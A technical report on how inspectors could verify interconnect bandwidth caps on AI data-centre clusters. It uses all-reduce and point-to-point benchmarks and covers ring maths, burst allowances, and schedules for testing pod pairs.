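# Inspector-run bandwidth tests for checking interconnect limits on AI clusters

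## What an interconnect limit is and why it needs checking

An interconnect limit is a cap on how fast groups of AI chips in a data centre can exchange data. Several proposals for international agreements on AI include one. Training a model, which means setting its internal numbers (its parameters) by running it over large amounts of data, requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. Serving, or inference, which means running the finished model to answer users' requests, requires far less traffic between groups of chips. A tight enough cap would therefore make training a large new model impractically slow while still letting the data centre serve models. Inspectors could also check a cap without seeing the models, the code or the users' data, which matters when the parties to an agreement are rival states. It is an open question whether they can confirm the cap by measuring the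 network themselves.

### How the chips connect

An accelerator is a chip for AI computation, such as a data-centre GPU. A node is one server, and it typically holds eight accelerators. Inside a node the accelerators exchange data over short and very fast links. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, put these links at about 600 GB/s for NVIDIA's A100 accelerators in a typical training cluster, against about 32 GB/s where the chips have to use the server's ordinary internal bus. Between nodes, data travels through network cards, cables and switches. In the reference design in NVIDIA's *Networking Physical Topologies*, each accelerator has 800 Gb/s of network bandwidth for this purpose. (A lower-case b stands for bits and a capital B for bytes, and a byte is eight bits, so 800 Gb/s is 100 GB/s.)

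A cluster usually has more than one network. NVIDIA specifies three: a compute network between the nodes, a second network that connects the nodes' CPUs to the outside, and a management network for administering the machines. A cap on the compute network alone would not limit the other two.

In discussions of interconnect limits, a pod is a group of accelerators with fast links to each other. It can be a single node, a rack of 72 accelerators or a dozen nodes. Traffic inside a pod is not capped. The inter-pod cap is the agreed maximum data rate into or out of a pod, and the limiter is the device or setting that enforces it. The host operates the data centre, and the inspector checks that the host complies.

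### Gradients against tokens

In a large training run, the developer puts a copy of the model on each of many pods and gives each copy different data. For each batch, every pod computes a gradient for every parameter, which is a number that shows which way to adjust the parameter and by how much. The pods then have to average their gradients before they start the next batch, because otherwise the copies would no longer match. They do this with an all-reduce, an operation in which every machine contributes an array of numbers and receives the combined result. Here the array has one number per parameter.

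Serving has no such step, because a pod's answer to a request does not depend on what any other pod is doing. The pod receives the request as a string of tokens (words or fragments of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary) and sends tokens back.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) works out the size of the difference for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. Meta did most of its training on pods of 128 accelerators, and the paper estimates that each batch took 6.2 seconds. At 16 bits per number, a full set of gradients is 812 GB. Each pod must send one set and receive another every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB/s in each direction. This is a low estimate of ordinary training traffic because it assumes that a central server collects and averages the gradients, and the schemes developers use move more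 data per pod.

For serving, Scher and Thiergart start from Meta's published throughput of about 5,000 input tokens a second on 16 accelerators, which they scale to 40,000 on a pod of 128. The model's vocabulary has 128,000 entries, so 17 bits can identify a token, and the pod takes in 85 KB/s. It outputs about 17 KB/s. As a cross-check, they calculated that a pod of the same size consumed 45 KB/s of tokens during training. The gradients thus need about 1.5 million times the bandwidth of the tokens. The weakest step, as they acknowledge, is the scaling from 16 accelerators to 128, because throughput per chip changes with the size of the pod and operators publish little about large serving clusters.

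Developers can narrow this gap by shrinking the gradient traffic, which leaves less room for choosing a cap. Scher and Thiergart account for low-communication training, in which pods work apart for long stretches and rarely exchange compressed updates, by assuming 100 times fewer exchanges and 100 times less data in each. This reduces the requirement to 8.12 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s. To slow even this run about a hundredfold, they arrive at a cap of 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s) in each direction, only about 1.5 times the 85 KB/s that serving needs. They present the cap as an illustration and describe the adjustment for low-communication training as a large source of error.

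Developers can also split one large model across pods by layers (pipeline parallelism), so that the pods exchange activations, the intermediate results for each token, instead of gradients. A token's ID number takes 17 bits, while its activation in Llama 3.1 405B is a list of 16,384 numbers. Scher and Thiergart estimate that sending activations takes at least 1,000 times as much traffic as sending tokens, compared with 1.5 million times for gradients. For a hypothetical model with activations of only 5,000 numbers, they find that the 1 Mb/s cap would let 12.5 tokens a second pass from one pod to the next, or 1,250 if compression gained a factor of 100. Meta's run processed about 2.6 million tokens a second, so even with that compression the restricted run would be some 2,000 times slower.

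Sarbakysh and Moskvin repeated the main comparison in July 2026 for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. One set of gradients is 1.342 TB, so a node that sends and receives one set every ten seconds needs about 2.6 × 10¹¹ bytes per second, which they round down to 10¹¹. For serving, they assume at most about 10,000 tokens per second per accelerator, two bytes per token and a unit of 72 accelerators. That gives 1.4 MB/s, or roughly 10⁶ bytes per second. Scher supervised the project, so it is not fully independent of the earlier estimate, but its inputs are newer and come from a different model.

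The ratio in these rounded figures is about 100,000, which is still very large but about one-fifteenth of the 2024 figure. Most of the drop comes from faster serving. With newer hardware and software, a unit with little more than half as many accelerators now takes in about 17 times as many bytes of tokens. A pod working at 1.4 MB/s, or about 11 Mb/s, would lose most of its output under a 1 Mb/s cap.

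Later suggestions are accordingly looser. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose 1 to 10 Mb/s as a starting point for negotiation between host and inspector, and 1 MB/s (8 Mb/s) as a hard limit for their own small test cluster. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from a company developing such a system, recommends 1 Gb/s for a pod of 72 accelerators, averaged over a minute. This allows for text traffic of 5 or 6 MB/s, including encryption and web protocol overhead, and for image-heavy requests, which could reach 30 to 60 MB/s. The figure deserves some caution because it comes from an appendix that an AI research tool generated, and the company has a commercial interest in a cap its customers would barely notice. Still, the proposals now span a factor of a thousand. A looser cap interferes less with the host's work but gives a covert training run proportionally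 more room. Lucid Computing estimates that raising its cap tenfold would cut the penalty on such a run tenfold.

### Why the cap must sometimes open

A serving pod has to load its model from outside the pod, and the model is as large as the gradients. At 1 Mb/s, loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod's memory would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest network equipment with a physical switch between a very slow setting (1 Mb/s) and normal speed (for example 400 Gb/s), and a rule that lets each pod use the fast setting occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. At 400 Gb/s the same load takes about 16 seconds. They leave the details to later work, including how long a pod could stay on the fast setting, which matters because an hour at 400 Gb/s would be enough to send more than 200 complete sets of gradients. However, exchanges bunched into one hour would help a training run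 much less than the same number spread over two days.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran into the same problem in their experiment, where loading the model exceeded the 1 MB/s limit but the serving traffic then stayed under it. They say the agreement could limit the total volume of data over a longer period or make an exception for rare bursts. Under a stricter arrangement, the host would place the weights on a server that the inspector trusts, which would check them before passing them on to the pod. They also point out that loading moves data in only one direction, whereas training needs both. A limiter that allowed fast traffic only into the pod would therefore let a new model load while still preventing the pod from sending gradients out quickly.

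Any of these exceptions makes the inspector's work harder. A cap that never opened would only require evidence that the slow equipment is in place. With an exception, the inspector also needs to know when the limiter was open, for how long, and whether it closed again.

### Why pods cannot be very small

Limiting every pod to a single node would be the simplest way to rule out large-scale training, but current models are too big for that. Llama 3.1 405B at 16-bit precision does not fit in the memory of a server with eight of NVIDIA's H100 accelerators, and newer models spread much further. *Benchmarking Methodology for AI Inference Serving Network Fabrics* (Calabria, Pignataro et al., 2026), a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, gives the example of a model that occupies 96 accelerators in 12 nodes of eight. The model is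 a mixture of experts, meaning it consists of many sub-networks of which each token uses only a few. Because the experts are distributed over 12 nodes, every step of every answer sends data to whichever nodes hold the right ones, and delay on those links slows each token. An inter-pod cap anywhere inside this group would make the model too slow to be useful, so all 12 nodes have to be in one pod.

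The draft also describes a need for fast links in serving. Many operators now split serving between two groups of nodes, one that reads the prompt and another that writes the answer. The first group must send the second the KV cache, the stored intermediate results for the prompt, which takes up several gigabytes for a single long prompt. Users would wait for that transfer before seeing the first word. Under a cap of 1 Mb/s, a single gigabyte would take more than two hours, so both groups must also share a pod. Operators may have to move equipment to do this, because Calabria and colleagues describe layouts that deliberately put the two groups behind separate switches.

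Scher and Thiergart's pod of 128 accelerators is large enough for the 96-accelerator example. Lucid Computing uses one rack of 72 accelerators as its pod, and calculates that the rack's 13.5 TB of fast memory is enough to serve a model of around 6 trillion parameters. Both choices are compromises, because larger pods make serving more efficient but also allow more training inside a single pod, where no cap applies.

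### Where the idea came from, and where it stands

The idea began in export control. In January 2024 Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published a working paper, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. According to its subtitle, its aim was to find technical solutions that would exempt items from two categories of export control (RAND's catalogue entry, as copied in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*). Among other things, the paper proposed the "fixed set", a group of chips that can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside.

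*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which each chip would be authorised to connect only to the other chips in its pod, and a secure hardware component would attest to the arrangement. Chips in large clusters fail regularly, so the set of chips in a pod cannot be completely fixed. The paper also describes an alternative, an adjustable cap on how many chips may connect or on their total bandwidth, which only a trusted body such as a regulator could raise. It leaves the right pod size and bandwidth as open research questions.

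Scher and Thiergart moved the limit from the chips to the network between them. A host can add network equipment to an existing cluster, so this can be done without waiting for a new generation of chips, but inspectors need physical access to the data centre. The limit is also easy to undo. They see this as both an advantage and a drawback, because states may be readier to sign an agreement that they can leave, but a government that changed its mind could quickly restore the fast connections.

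The idea has since become common in proposed agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found restrictions on bandwidth or latency (the delay on a link) in five. These are Scher and Thiergart's report, Harack and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), and three other 2025 proposals whose lead authors are, respectively, Al Ramiah, Aguirre and Scher. The other three rely on different controls, such as on-site inspectors, a registry of where chips are, or approval before training starts.

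Engineering work has started only recently. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried the mechanism on two nodes with software that the host runs, and they say a host could easily fake the results. They also report that Amodo, another group working on verification, built a prototype limiter from programmable network cards in 2026. Lucid Computing had neither built nor attacked its own design when it published the brief. No one has yet reported a trial on a working cluster of production size.

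The plans for checking the limit rely mostly on physical measures. Scher and Thiergart propose random inspections, security cameras trained on the equipment, and control over where the cables and switches come from. They also propose a metal enclosure around each pod to block radio signals, since a hidden wireless link at 500 Mb/s, about the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough to bring a pod into a training run. Lucid Computing proposes a similar mix of cameras, locked enclosures and spot inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a wider regime, with inspectors permanently on site and measurements of network traffic from outside the chips. They expect this to be sufficient, if only because inspectors could shut down the whole facility as a last resort. None of these accounts of how to verify the limit sets out a protocol for an active test, in which inspectors send their own traffic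 across the edge of a pod and measure how much gets through.

A camera can record the position of a switch and a seal can show that nobody has opened a cabinet, but neither measures a data rate. The equipment behind the limiter can still run far faster than the cap allows. A link with a line rate (the highest speed its hardware supports) of 400 Gb/s could carry 400,000 times as much as a limit of 1 Mb/s. This margin is growing. According to AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026), network bandwidth is roughly doubling every two years, and 800 Gb/s links are now giving way to 1.6 Tb/s. If the limiter is wrongly configured or has been left in its fast position, a short measurement should reveal it at once.

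The measurement would not have to be very precise. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, the covert run the cap is meant to slow needs 13.1 MB/s, or about 105 Mb/s, per pod. An inspector testing a declared path therefore only has to tell 1 Mb/s from about 100 Mb/s.

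## How an all-reduce test measures the speed of a link

Operators routinely time all-reduces when they bring a cluster into service, and inspectors could use the same free software. The benchmark fills a buffer (a block of memory) on each machine with numbers, has the machines sum their buffers, and records how long this takes. To calculate the link speed from this time, the inspector needs to know how much data each machine had to send.

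### Around the ring

The usual method for large buffers is the ring all-reduce, in which each machine sends only to the next one in the ring and the last machine sends to the first. Patarasuk and Yuan, in *Bandwidth Optimal All-reduce Algorithms for Clusters of Workstations*, built it from existing parts and proved that no all-reduce method can send less data.

Suppose machines 0, 1, 2 and 3 each hold an 8 GB buffer, split into four 2 GB segments numbered 0 to 3. The exchange takes six rounds, and in every round the four machines send one segment each at the same time.

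| Round | Machine 0 sends to 1 | Machine 1 sends to 2 | Machine 2 sends to 3 | Machine 3 sends to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | segment 3 | segment 0 | segment 1 | segment 2 |
| 2 | segment 2 | segment 3 | segment 0 | segment 1 |
| 3 | segment 1 | segment 2 | segment 3 | segment 0 |
| 4 | segment 0 | segment 1 | segment 2 | segment 3 |
| 5 | segment 3 | segment 0 | segment 1 | segment 2 |
| 6 | segment 2 | segment 3 | segment 0 | segment 1 |

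In rounds 1 to 3, each machine adds the segment it receives to its own copy and passes on the sum in the next round. Segment 0, for example, starts at machine 1. Machines 2, 3 and 0 then add their own numbers in turn, which leaves machine 0 with the finished total. Likewise, machine 1 ends up with the finished segment 1, and so on. In rounds 4 to 6, the machines pass the finished segments around the ring without adding anything, until each machine has all four.

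By then each machine has sent six segments of 2 GB, or 12 GB, which is 1.5 times the size of its buffer. With N machines, there are N − 1 rounds of adding and N − 1 rounds of copying. Each machine sends 1/N of the buffer per round, so it sends 2(N − 1)/N times the buffer in total. That is 1.75 times the buffer for eight machines and close to twice the buffer for a large cluster.

Patarasuk and Yuan prove that this is the minimum by first considering a single number on each machine. Every other machine can send its number to machine 0, which adds them up and sends the total back to each, using 2(N − 1) messages. They then show that no scheme can use fewer. Two machines need two messages, because one message can inform only one of them. For a larger group, they take any scheme that works, leave out one machine, and show that the rest can complete their own sum with at least two fewer messages.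 Each extra machine therefore adds at least two messages. Since the N machines must send at least 2(N − 1) messages in total for every number in the buffer, at least one of them must send at least 2(N − 1)/N times the buffer.

The per-machine figure holds when the data is uncompressed and the machines do all the adding themselves. Some switches can add the numbers passing through them, and *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) notes that vendors' software increasingly uses such switches. With one of these switches, each machine sends its buffer once instead of almost twice, so a calculation that still uses the ring's factor overstates the link speed by up to a factor of two.

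### Algorithm bandwidth and bus bandwidth

The simplest speed to calculate is the size of the buffer divided by the time, or the algorithm bandwidth. It understates the speed of the links, because each machine sends more than one buffer's worth of data. Bus bandwidth corrects for this:

bus bandwidth = (S / t) × 2(N − 1)/N

Here S is the size of the buffer, t is the time and N is the number of participants. In *What is the busBW in nccl-tests?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, Robert Crovella explains that the benchmark measures only the algorithm bandwidth and calculates the bus bandwidth from it, so that users can compare the result with a direct measurement of the hardware. The factor differs between operations, and is 1 for a broadcast, in which one machine sends the same data to all.

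In a sample run in AMD's *RDMA and RCCL Benchmarking*, eight accelerators in one node summed a buffer of 8.59 GB in 40.9 ms, which is an algorithm bandwidth of 210 GB/s. Multiplying by 1.75 gives a bus bandwidth of 367.5 GB/s. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has an equivalent test for its own Trainium chips that labels its results GB/s but counts in gibibytes, which are 7% larger than gigabytes.

Bus bandwidth equals the speed of a link only if all the links in the ring are alike. *NCCL*, a guide from CSCS, the Swiss supercomputing centre that runs the Alps machine, includes a test on two nodes with four accelerators each. With the largest buffer (134 MB), the bus bandwidth was 123 GB/s. That is more than the network can carry, because each Alps node has four 200 Gb/s network cards, or 100 GB/s in total in each direction (De Sensi, Pichetti and colleagues, *Exploring GPU-to-GPU Communication*,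 2024). The accelerators in each node probably first summed their data over the fast internal links, so that only two totals had to cross the network. The factor is 1 for two participants, compared with 1.75 for eight, so the network traffic would have run at about 70 GB/s.

An inspector testing an inter-pod cap should set N to the number of pods, regardless of how many accelerators each pod contributes, because only traffic between pods passes through a limiter.

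### Why small buffers read slow

Sending a message takes time even if the message is almost empty. Purdue University's *AI DC Networking Collectives*, a set of lecture slides, gives the usual model, in which the time for a message is a fixed start-up delay α plus the size of the message divided by the bandwidth B. The delay covers such things as launching the transfer and the signal's travel time. A ring all-reduce consists of 2(N − 1) rounds, each with a message of size S/N, so

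t = 2(N − 1) × (α + S/(N × B))

Patarasuk and Yuan left the delay out of their analysis but acknowledged that it can be significant in practice. In AMD's sample run, the all-reduce took between 42 and 60 µs for buffers from 8 bytes to 128 KB. At 1 MB it took 53 µs, a bus bandwidth of about 35 GB/s, which is a tenth of what the same hardware reached with the largest buffer. If the delays add up to 50 µs and the data move at 367 GB/s, a buffer of about 10 MB should reach half that speed, and the 8 MB run did reach 180 GB/s.

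The delay grows with the number of machines, because a longer ring has more rounds. Communication libraries therefore use other methods for small buffers. Shen, Korzh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Every μs Matters* that tree-based methods need a number of rounds proportional only to the logarithm of N. On four accelerators, their own method cut the time of a small all-reduce to 2.37 µs, from 11.0 µs with a ring.

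The measured speed also depends on the protocol the library uses to send each message. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes three protocols in NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL. The one for large messages comes close to the link's full speed but adds about 6 µs of latency per hop. The one with the lowest latency adds only about 1 µs but reaches just 25 to 50% of full speed. NCCL chooses between them automatically, so a small test message may be sent with a protocol that can't reach the link's full speed.

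An ordinary speed test needs a large buffer, and AMD bases its pass mark on an 8 GB one. The summary line at the end of the output is misleading because it averages over all buffer sizes. That average was 112 GB/s in AMD's run and 19.8 GB/s in CSCS's, where the largest buffer reached 123 GB/s.

### The standard tools and their pass marks

The most common all-reduce benchmark is `all_reduce_perf`, part of the free nccl-tests suite. NVIDIA's *Benchmarking* describes the suite as a check on the speed and correctness of NCCL. AMD's library has a matching suite, the RCCL tests, which uses the same commands and prints the same columns. The user sets the smallest and largest buffer sizes and the step between them. For each size, the program prints the time in microseconds, the algorithm bandwidth, the bus bandwidth and the number of wrong results. An inspector would also want the last column, since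 a zero there means the machines did compute the sum.

Unlike an all-reduce test, `ib_write_bw` tests a single path between two machines and does no summing. One machine's network card writes directly into the other's memory, which is called remote direct memory access (RDMA). The program prints peak and average rates for message sizes from 2 bytes to 8 MB. In a sample run from AMD, 4 KB messages reached 92% of the top speed. Up to 128 messages could be under way at once, so their start-up delays overlapped. Related programs measure delay or use other kinds of transfer.

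Operators run both kinds of test to locate faults. NVIDIA's *Performance and tuning* advises users to suspect the library's settings before the network if `ib_write_bw` reaches the expected speed and the all-reduce does not.

Acceptance tests, which buyers use to decide whether new equipment works, set minimum values for these measurements. AMD's *Network Validation* first checks, without sending any traffic, that every network card reports a speed of 400,000 Mb/s. Any lower figure is a failure. In the traffic tests, a 400 Gb/s card has to reach 380 Gb/s from card to card through a switch and 370 Gb/s from accelerator to accelerator. The all-reduce inside one node has to exceed 304 GB/s, which the sample run did by about 20%, but this test does not measure the network because its traffic never leaves the node. AMD also tells operators to run the two-machine tests for at least eight hours,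 to see whether the network holds up under sustained load.

NVIDIA's software, described in *Run NCCL Benchmarks*, automates the comparison by measuring bus bandwidth and checking it against a threshold for the type of accelerator. A result below the threshold points to a degraded link, a wrong setting or a faulty card. NVIDIA has not published the thresholds.

### How close real clusters come to line rate

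De Sensi and colleagues measured the networks of the supercomputers Alps, Leonardo and LUMI by sending 1 GB blocks back and forth between accelerators in different nodes. When both nodes were on the same switch, all three systems reached 95% of the theoretical maximum bandwidth. Between distant parts of the network, Alps and LUMI lost about 1%. On Leonardo the average fell from 395 to 328 Gb/s, and the slowest transfer ran at 216 Gb/s.

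On Leonardo, other users' traffic caused the variation in transfer speed. By default, all jobs there shared one class of service, meaning one set of queues in the switches. When the researchers moved their test to an unused class, the gap between the fastest and slowest transfers shrank to less than 1%. The interference grows with scale, and it halved the speed of an all-reduce on 1,024 accelerators.

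Software settings made a larger difference than traffic. With the vendors' default settings, the three systems ran far below their potential. On Alps and LUMI, one change to how the library assigns work to processors made the all-reduce up to six times faster, and another change gave a further factor of three. Some settings took days to find, and the researchers had to consult the manufacturers' engineers about some of them. In CSCS's guide, the two-node test that had reached 123 GB/s reached only 5.4 GB/s on the same nodes without the plugin that lets NCCL use the Alps network properly.

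A single slow link can also lower the result of the whole test. Ferrero and colleagues simulated 16 accelerators on 400 Gb/s links and slowed one accelerator's link by 50, 75 and 88%. With the fixed transfer schedules that current libraries use, the entire operation slowed to the speed of that link. In field data they cite, slowdowns due to congestion lasted 72 minutes on average, so an operator who repeats a test five minutes later will probably get the same low figure.

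Nearly all of these effects lower the measured bandwidth. An operator checking whether a link is fast enough has to rule them out one by one before blaming the hardware. For an inspector enforcing a cap, a reading above the cap is strong evidence that the link exceeds it, but a low reading could have many causes, including some the host controls.

### From a minimum speed to a maximum

To test a cap, the inspector runs the same operation and checks whether the speed stays below a limit. The main practical change is a smaller buffer. Suppose the inspector picks one machine in each of eight pods and runs a ring all-reduce with a 1 GB buffer. Each machine has to send 1.75 GB, which takes 35 ms at 50 GB/s, the line rate of a 400 Gb/s link. At Scher and Thiergart's cap of 125 KB/s, it takes 14,000 seconds, or almost four hours. With a 1 MB buffer, the test takes 14 seconds at the cap, because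 each machine sends a 125 KB segment in each of the 14 rounds, and each round lasts one second.

| Rate out of each pod | What the rate represents | 1 GB buffer | 1 MB buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 GB/s | 400 Gb/s link, no limiter | 35 ms | 35 µs plus start-up delay |
| 125 MB/s | Lucid Computing's proposed cap | 14 s | 14 ms |
| 13.1 MB/s | covert training run in Scher and Thiergart's estimate | 134 s | 0.13 s |
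| 1 MB/s | Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit for their test cluster | 1,750 s | 1.75 s |
| 125 KB/s | Scher and Thiergart's cap | 14,000 s | 14 s |

A 1 MB test underestimates the speed of a fast link because of start-up delays, but the error is too small to hide a limiter that isn't working. Without a working limiter, the transfer would take 35 µs and the start-up delays perhaps another 50 µs, so the measured speed would be about 20 GB/s instead of 50 GB/s, still some 160,000 times the cap. With a working limiter, the test takes 14 seconds, and a 50 µs delay is negligible. The inspector could set the minimum passing time at 1.4 seconds, which corresponds to 10 Mb/s, ten times the cap and about a tenth of the speed the covert run would need.

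The standard tools print bandwidth in GB/s to two decimal places, so any speed below 5 MB/s, including 125 KB/s, appears as 0.00. The inspector has to work from the column of times instead. The usual sequence of tests would also take far too long. AMD's example command doubles the buffer from 8 bytes to 8 GB and times each size 20 times in two variants, which would take about 110 days across a capped connection between eight pods. A limiter might also block RDMA altogether. `ib_write_bw` would then not run, but an all-reduce should still work because NCCL can fall back on ordinary internet protocols, as it did in CSCS's slow run.

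The host's own traffic uses part of the cap while the test runs. A pod receiving 85 KB/s of user requests, as in Scher and Thiergart's serving example, has only 40 KB/s left in that direction, so the 14-second test would take about 44 seconds. The inspector can ask the host to stop serving for a minute, or add the host's traffic to the measured speed.

A limiter that caps outbound traffic but not inbound, so that models can load, is harder to detect. An all-reduce between capped pods cannot show whether the inbound side is open, because every sender is behind its own limiter. To measure inbound speed, the inspector would have to send data into the pod from a machine without a limiter, such as a storage server.

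A ring all-reduce runs at the speed of its slowest link, so if seven limiters work and an eighth is open, the test would not detect the open one. The inspector therefore has to test pairs of machines as well.

### Limiters that allow bursts

Many limiters do not hold traffic to the cap at every instant. A common design, which engineers call a token bucket (its tokens have nothing to do with text), keeps an allowance of b bytes that refills at the capped rate r. Data pass at line rate as long as the allowance lasts, and after that only as fast as it refills. Ordinary traffic is uneven, so this spares users needless delays. In a test of t seconds, however, up to b + r × t bytes can get through, and the average speed comes out as

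r + b/t

Suppose a limiter has a cap of 125 KB/s and a burst allowance of 1 MB. In the 1 MB all-reduce, each machine sends 1.75 MB. The first 1 MB goes through almost at once and the remaining 0.75 MB takes six seconds, so the test measures 292 KB/s, more than twice the cap. With a 2 MB allowance, the whole test would fit within the burst, and a working limiter would appear to impose no cap.

Averaging periods have the same effect. Lucid Computing's cap, averaged over a minute, allows 7.5 GB in any minute. A pod could send all of it in 0.15 seconds over a 400 Gb/s link, then send nothing for the rest of the minute. An all-reduce with a 1 GB buffer, which needs 1.75 GB from each pod, could finish in 35 ms at full line rate without breaching the cap.

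By the same formula, a test has to last at least b/(e × r) seconds for its reading to be no more than a fraction e above the cap. With the 1 MB allowance, an 80-second test using a buffer of about 6.3 MB on each machine brings the reading within 10% of the cap. If the inspector only has to tell 1 Mb/s from 100 Mb/s, a reading of up to twice the cap is acceptable, and 8 seconds is enough. For a cap averaged over a minute, these tests would take ten minutes and one minute. The agreement has to state the size of the allowance as well as the cap, because a host that could choose its own allowance could explain away almost any fast reading.

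The inspector can also remove the effect of the burst by comparing two tests of different sizes. With the 1 MB allowance, a 1 MB buffer takes 6 seconds and a 2 MB buffer takes 20. The second test sends 1.75 MB more and takes 14 seconds longer, which gives exactly 125 KB/s. Any fixed start-up delay cancels in the same way. The inspector should wait at least 8 seconds between the tests so that the allowance is full again.

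A record of the speed over time would show the burst as a fast start followed by a flat line, but the all-reduce tools do not provide such a record. De Sensi and colleagues wrote their own benchmark partly because nccl-tests and the RCCL tests do not report the time of each repetition. The tools also run several untimed warm-up rounds (five in AMD's example), which may use up the burst allowance before timing starts and leave only the sustained rate in the results. `ib_write_bw` is more convenient because an option sets how many seconds it runs, and a peak far above the average would point to a burst. At 125 KB/s, even the eight-hour run that AMD recommends would move only 3.6 GB.

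Scher and Thiergart's fast setting for loading models is a much larger burst allowance. If a pod may use it once every 48 hours, a test would have to run for 20 days to measure a speed within 10% of the sustained rate. No inspector can occupy a link for that long, so a test cannot replace a log of each time the limiter opened.

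## Finding which machines can reach each other

Before any testing, the host should give the inspector a map of the cluster that shows which nodes belong to which pod, which networks each node connects to, and where the limiters are. The inspector can use the map to predict the result of every speed test. Two nodes in the same pod should exchange data at close to line rate, while two nodes in different pods should exchange it no faster than the cap, if they can connect at all. The inspector then looks for connections faster than predicted. A cluster of 1,000 pods has 499,500 pairs of pods, and checking them all takes from minutes to weeks, depending on the method.

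### Why one large all-reduce is a poor map

The simplest test would be a single all-reduce with one node from every pod. In a ring of 1,000 pods, data crosses 1,000 hops (links from one machine to the next), which covers 0.2% of the pairs of pods. A ring also runs only as fast as its slowest hop.

If 999 hops run at 50 GB/s and the limiter on the remaining one works, a test with a 1 MB buffer takes 16 seconds, because that hop has to carry almost 2 MB. The test would also take 16 seconds if all the limiters worked. A reading at the cap therefore proves only that at least one hop is slow. The tree-shaped all-reduces that NCCL also uses have the same weakness, since every machine's numbers have to travel through the tree before any machine has the total.

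Operators have the reverse problem of finding a slow link among fast ones. Ferrero and colleagues point out that the total time of an operation can reveal a slowdown but not which path caused it. The operator at least knows that something is wrong, whereas a fast link among slow ones does not show up in the total.

Changing the order of the ring helps very little. *SuperBench* (2024), a paper on the system that Microsoft's Azure cloud uses to test its AI clusters, notes that n nodes can form a ring in n! orders and that different orders use different links. But a ring is fast only if every hop in it is fast. If ten of the 1,000 pods share an undeclared fast network, a ring of eight pods picked at random would run fast only if all eight came from those ten. The chance of that is about 2 in 10¹⁸, compared with 1 in 11,100 for a single pair picked at random.

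### Testing pairs, many at a time

In an all-reduce between two machines, each sends exactly one buffer's worth of data, so a 1 MB test between two capped pods takes 8 seconds at 125 KB/s. At 13.1 MB/s, the rate that Scher and Thiergart's covert training run needs, it would take 76 ms.

Testing 499,500 pairs one after another would take 46 days. Each pod has its own limiter, so a test between pods A and B does not slow one between C and D, and half as many tests as there are pods can run at once. *SuperBench* schedules them with the circle method, which tournament organisers use so that every team plays every other. For six pods, the inspector writes A, B, C in one row and F, E, D below it, then tests each pod in the top row with the one beneath it. For the next round, A stays in place and the other five move one place clockwise.

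| Round | Tests that run at the same time |
|---|---|
| 1 | A–F, B–E, C–D |
| 2 | A–E, F–D, B–C |
| 3 | A–D, E–C, F–B |
| 4 | A–C, D–B, E–F |
| 5 | A–B, C–F, D–E |

Five rounds cover all 15 pairs. For 1,000 pods, the same method takes 999 rounds of 500 tests each. At 8 seconds a round, that is about 2.2 hours.

This assumes that the pods stop serving. If they keep serving and only 40 KB/s of the cap is free, each round takes 25 seconds and the whole schedule takes about 7 hours. However, the inspector doesn't have to wait for every test to finish. A link running at ten times the cap would finish its test in 0.8 seconds, so the inspector could stop each round at that point and complete the schedule in about 13 minutes, plus the time to set up each round's connections.

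Burst allowances matter less here than in a single test. A limiter that lets 1 MB through at full speed would make the first round look uncapped, but the allowance then stays used up as long as the inspector leaves no long gaps between rounds.

Running the tests in parallel can hide an undeclared link. If 500 tests crossed the same undeclared 500 Mb/s link at once, each would get about 1 Mb/s from it, and the readings would look almost normal. Retesting some of the pairs one at a time would reveal the link, because a single test would get its full bandwidth.

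#### Testing every node

The schedule uses one node from each pod, so it would miss a fast link attached to another node. With 16 nodes to a pod, there are 256 node pairs between any two pods and nearly 128 million across the cluster. All 16 nodes share one cap, so running their tests at the same time saves no time. At 1 MB per test, testing every pair takes 256 times as long as the original schedule, or almost 24 days.

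The inspector can shorten the testing by sending less data. If the 16 nodes in a pod each send 62.5 KB to a partner in the other pod, the round still takes 8 seconds. Sixteen rounds with different partners cover all 256 combinations, and testing the whole cluster takes about a day and a half. A covert link at 13.1 MB/s would deliver 62.5 KB in 5 ms, so the smaller test can still detect it.

Some nodes will be out of order. When Azure tested more than 24,000 accelerators over 90 days as it built new clusters, it set aside 10.36% of the nodes as defective because they had failed a test or performed worse than normal. A node running 10% below normal speed makes no difference to a test of the cap, but a test that fails to run shouldn't count as a pass. A node that can't run the test at all prevents testing of every pair it belongs to, so the inspector needs a second node in each pod to take its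 place.

#### A quick check

*SuperBench* also has a much faster scan that uses the declared layout. In the first round, every node tests a partner on the same switch. In the second, the partner is two levels of switches away, and in the third it is on the far side of the network. A three-level network needs three rounds, however many nodes it has.

This would let an inspector check every pod's limiter in under half a minute. However, it tests each pod against only three of its 999 possible partners, and it relies on the host's map to choose them.

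### Splitting the cluster in half

Engineers often describe a network by its bisection bandwidth, the total rate at which one half of the machines can send data to the other half. In *Evaluating Modern GPU Interconnect*, Li, Song and colleagues (2019) calculate it for NVIDIA's DGX-2, a server with 16 accelerators on two boards. Each board has six switches, each switch has eight links to the other board, and each link carries 25 GB/s in each direction. The total is 1.2 TB/s in each direction, or 2.4 TB/s counting both, which is the figure they report.

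If half the pods in a capped cluster of 1,000 each send to the other half at 125 KB/s, their combined bandwidth should be 62.5 MB/s. A fast path adds to this total, unlike in a ring, so one uncapped 400 Gb/s link would raise it about 800-fold.

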